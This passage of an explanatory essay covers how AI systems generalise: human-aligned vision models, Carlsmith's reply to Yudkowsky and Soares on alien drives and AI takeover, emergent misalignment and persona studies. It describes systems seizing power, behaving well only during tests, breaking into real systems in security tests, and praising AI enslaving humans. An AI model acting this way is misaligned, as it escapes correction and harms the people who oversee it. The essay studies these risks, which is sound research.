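exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

If the fox and cat have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have 0, the starfish is the odd one out with a probability of about 79%.

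The students changed most on broad distinctions, such as animals against furniture. On new triplets of this kind, they agreed with the majority of people 66% to 69% of the time, up from 36% to 57% before the training. Guessing would give 33%. Their uncertainty also came to resemble people's, as its correlation with how long people took to choose on these triplets rose from little or none to about 0.5.

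They also generalised better. When the models had to learn new categories from a single picture of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model's accuracy on breeds of pets rose 2.7-fold. All the models improved when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures. They all improved on photographs chosen because they fool most networks, too, and the largest gain there was 9.5 percentage points.

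This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the representations and then measured the effect. But the figures compare each model with itself before the extra training, so some of the gain could come from more training in sorting pictures into groups, whether or not the groups were human-like. The tests also used categories that people invented, so a model that groups animals as people do has an advantage in recognising animals.

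### Whether halfway is worse

A model could become more human-like and do worse. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, derive this from a game between a teacher and a student. The teacher sees a new object and describes it by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this one or to that one?" If the student's own view of the objects would reverse each answer with probability ε, the information that gets through per answer, in bits, is

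C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With ε = 0, each answer conveys one bit. With ε = 0.1, it conveys 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers, and with ε = 0.5 the answers are useless. With ε = 0.9, each answer conveys 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can reverse them. A plot of performance against agreement should therefore be U-shaped.

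Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human judgements of similarity. The table shows average accuracy for the five models most like people, the five nearest the average and the five least like people, on one of their three measures.

| Test pictures | Most like people | Average | Least like people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
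| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Every row shows a U-shaped pattern, and across all the models, those further from average alignment also tended to learn better from few examples. But the theory probably doesn't explain this. A model whose groupings were unrelated to people's would agree with them half the time, which is the worst case under the theory. To benefit from low agreement, a model would have to reverse people's groupings, placing a dog closer to a lorry than to a wolf, which seems unlikely in a network that classifies photographs well.

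Differences in design are a more ordinary explanation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that models of the same type clustered together. The BEiT models were very unlike people but learned well from few examples, while nearly all the MobileNets, which had low to medium alignment, learned badly. Muttenthaler and colleagues avoided this problem by changing each model's alignment while keeping its design. Their results suggest that aligning a model more closely with people usually helps, though eight comparisons showed no improvement.

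The benefit also depends on the subject. In the study of 491 models, alignment measured on everyday pictures predicted learning best on other everyday objects, less well on clothing, and least well on handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that for problems like protein folding, where human intuition helps little, a model should match the physics instead.

### Alien drives

A system can sort pictures as people do and still have quite different goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current methods will produce such systems. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking personally, set out and answered their argument in a talk in December 2025. As Carlsmith restates it, training gives a system a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour. People would consider the world that best satisfies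 those drives worthless. In this argument, a superintelligent system will be able to take over and create that world.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the strange drives. Animals couldn't aim at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, but language models learn human concepts from human writing, and those concepts could shape their motives. Carlsmith still considers strange drives plausible and asks what would follow from them.

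The reply is that strangeness only means a system will behave oddly on some inputs outside its training. The system may still behave normally on the inputs that matter, and its odd behaviour may not involve seizing power. Image classifiers are strange in this sense, since someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus while people still see a gorilla. Yet classifiers do reasonably well on ordinary new pictures. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares need perfect generalisation only because they imagine a system with unlimited power over the world. He argues that developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely and let people correct them.

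This does show a gap in the argument. But a classifier's mistake is usually one wrong label, whereas a powerful system might make a mistake that nobody can undo, so "reasonably well" would not be enough. The inputs that matter can also look ordinary. In the 2026 security tests, a configuration error was enough to make models break into real systems. Those incidents fit Carlsmith's view that imperfect behaviour need not be catastrophic, but they are poor evidence about much more powerful systems.

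A member of the audience raised a stronger objection. An image classifier labels the pictures it is given, but a capable planner searches through many options, and searching for the best one tends to turn up unusual cases that fit one of two similar concepts but not the other. Suppose a system considers a million plans, and its rule against harmful ones wrongly lets through one plan in 10,000, or about 100 in total. If harmfulness is unrelated to a plan's score, the top plan has only a one in 10,000 chance of being among them. But if harmful plans tend to score higher, for instance because they ignore effects on other people, the top plan will almost certainly be one of them, even though the rule is just as accurate.

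Carlsmith agrees that search is a reason for concern, and suggests building systems that reject certain actions outright instead of maximising some measure of good behaviour. An honest person refuses to lie but does not spend the day looking for the most honest sentence. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be safe to deal with. This approach would prevent a system from pushing the concept of honesty to extremes. However, the rule in the earlier example already works by rejection, and it fails when the system searches for high-scoring plans among those the rule permits. Carlsmith acknowledges this and says it isn't clear how hard it would be to make the rules robust enough. The difficulty depends largely on how strongly a system pursues long-term results, because that gives it a reason to look for exceptions.

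Another objection is that a sudden leap in capability would make new situations differ much more from old ones. Carlsmith largely accepts this, and distinguishes giving a known system new inputs from changing the system itself. Someone might get to know a simulated human brain very well before trusting it with an important job, but it would be foolish to give it an untested intelligence-enhancing drug on its first day. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to hold capability fixed while they test a system and gradually give it more options. This is sensible advice, but it would not help if competition led developers to skip the tests or if a system deliberately behaved well during them.

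### Generalising by character

Some experiments suggest that models extend behaviour in ways people would recognise. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI enslaving humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

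*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes one explanation, the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah. A model learns from human writing to imitate many characters, and later training changes which of them it is likely to play. Suppose the model initially gives a malicious character a 1% probability and a helpful one 99%, and the malicious character is ten times as likely to hide a flaw in code it writes. Training on three examples of hidden flaws multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 1,000, from 1:99 to about 10:1, which makes it about 91% likely. If the user in those examples had asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the examples would not be evidence of malice. This fits the finding that misalignment spreads less when the training prompts explicitly request the bad behaviour.

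Real training doesn't calculate probabilities in this way, and the effect turns out to depend on things that have no obvious counterpart in human character. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. They found that

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

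where p_trained and p_new are the shares of unsafe answers on the trained subject and a new one, and Φ⁻¹ is the stretched scale on which the accuracies of image classifiers also form a line. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, for example, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of questions on the trained subject would do so on 31% of the others, and one at 90% would reach 61%.

For any pair of subjects, such as medicine and home repairs, roughly the same line fitted models from different developers. The line was less reliable for models that the researchers had left out of the fit. For those models, it explained a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% in flattery.

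Changing the learning rate or the amount of training moved models along the line. But once a model had learned the unsafe behaviour well, training only the last three layers made unsafe advice spread less to other subjects for the same level of unsafe behaviour on the trained subject. For medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers. A model can apparently learn to give bad medical advice without giving bad advice in general, so the training examples alone do not determine how it behaves on other subjects. Flattery, however, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

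Hunter and colleagues tested the comparison with human character more directly. They strengthened 24 traits in three models, one at a time, and measured how the others changed. To predict these changes, they had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate how strongly the corresponding traits go together in people. When the models learned from examples, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the actual changes. The changes in other models trained the same way predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

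Some of the failed predictions are important. Training models to be cooperative made them more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would lead us to expect. The pattern also differed between training on examples and training by reward. Both were supposed to bring out the same trait, so the difference is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the persona account. Each experiment was run only once, but the disagreement between methods was large, with a correlation of 0.42.

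Training models to match people's answers can also have odd side effects. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained models to reproduce the spread of human answers to surveys. The models could handle new questions on the same subject, and sometimes on related subjects, but could lose creative ability. Jo concludes that such generalisation is inherently unpredictable. Mukherjee and colleagues' lines are a reason to doubt that it is inherently so, but they come from measuring models, not from intuition about people.

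### When likeness to people helps

A system can be predictable without resembling people, as a pocket calculator is. Resembling people also does not guarantee predictability, because people are often hard to predict.

People often generalise unevenly, according to a review by Thalmann and Schulz (2025). People who practise a memory task get much better at it but typically do no better on very similar tasks. They also prefer simple rules even where these don't fit. In one experiment, people and rats learned to sort objects into categories that depended on two features at once. Both learned equally well, but on new objects the rats did about as well as before and the people did much worse. Someone who knew only that the people had mastered the training objects would have overestimated how well they would do on new ones.

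People's conduct is harder to predict than their skill. A bookkeeper who has been honest for years may behave differently when in debt and alone with the accounts, and may not have expected to. Employers who know their staff well still pay for audits and require two signatures on large cheques. A model with a human-like character would need similar checks, and it might face a situation no person has faced. Carlsmith points out that a human living as an AI does would be in a very abnormal position, so experience of how people behave would be a poor guide.

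Human-like mistakes also have a drawback, because people checking a model's answers may miss more of them. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and a person checks every answer. If the mistakes look strange to people, the checker might miss a fifth of them, leaving 2% of all answers wrong. If they are mistakes the checker would also make, the checker might miss four-fifths, leaving 8%. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI can make good teams because they have different strengths, and that it is enough for a model's results to fit human concepts even if its way of reaching them does not. The paper also reports that in many fields such teams do worse than the better partner alone, so having different strengths does not guarantee a good team.

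A model's similarity to people should help most in predicting its behaviour when the task uses categories that people made, the model resembles people in the ways that affect the answer, and the person making the prediction has seen people handle similar cases. Sorting holiday photographs meets all three conditions. Running a company's finances for a year meets them much less well, and it also gives a system that pursues profit a reason to find exceptions to its rules.

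A fairly simple experiment could test whether people are better at predicting a model's mistakes when the model is more human-like. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their aligned vision models, so researchers could show people some of a model's answers from before and after alignment, then ask which new pictures each version will get wrong. Vafa and colleagues used a similar method with questions instead of pictures. The aligned model will probably make fewer mistakes, so the comparison should use equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each version. Otherwise people could appear to understand the aligned model better just by expecting it to be right.
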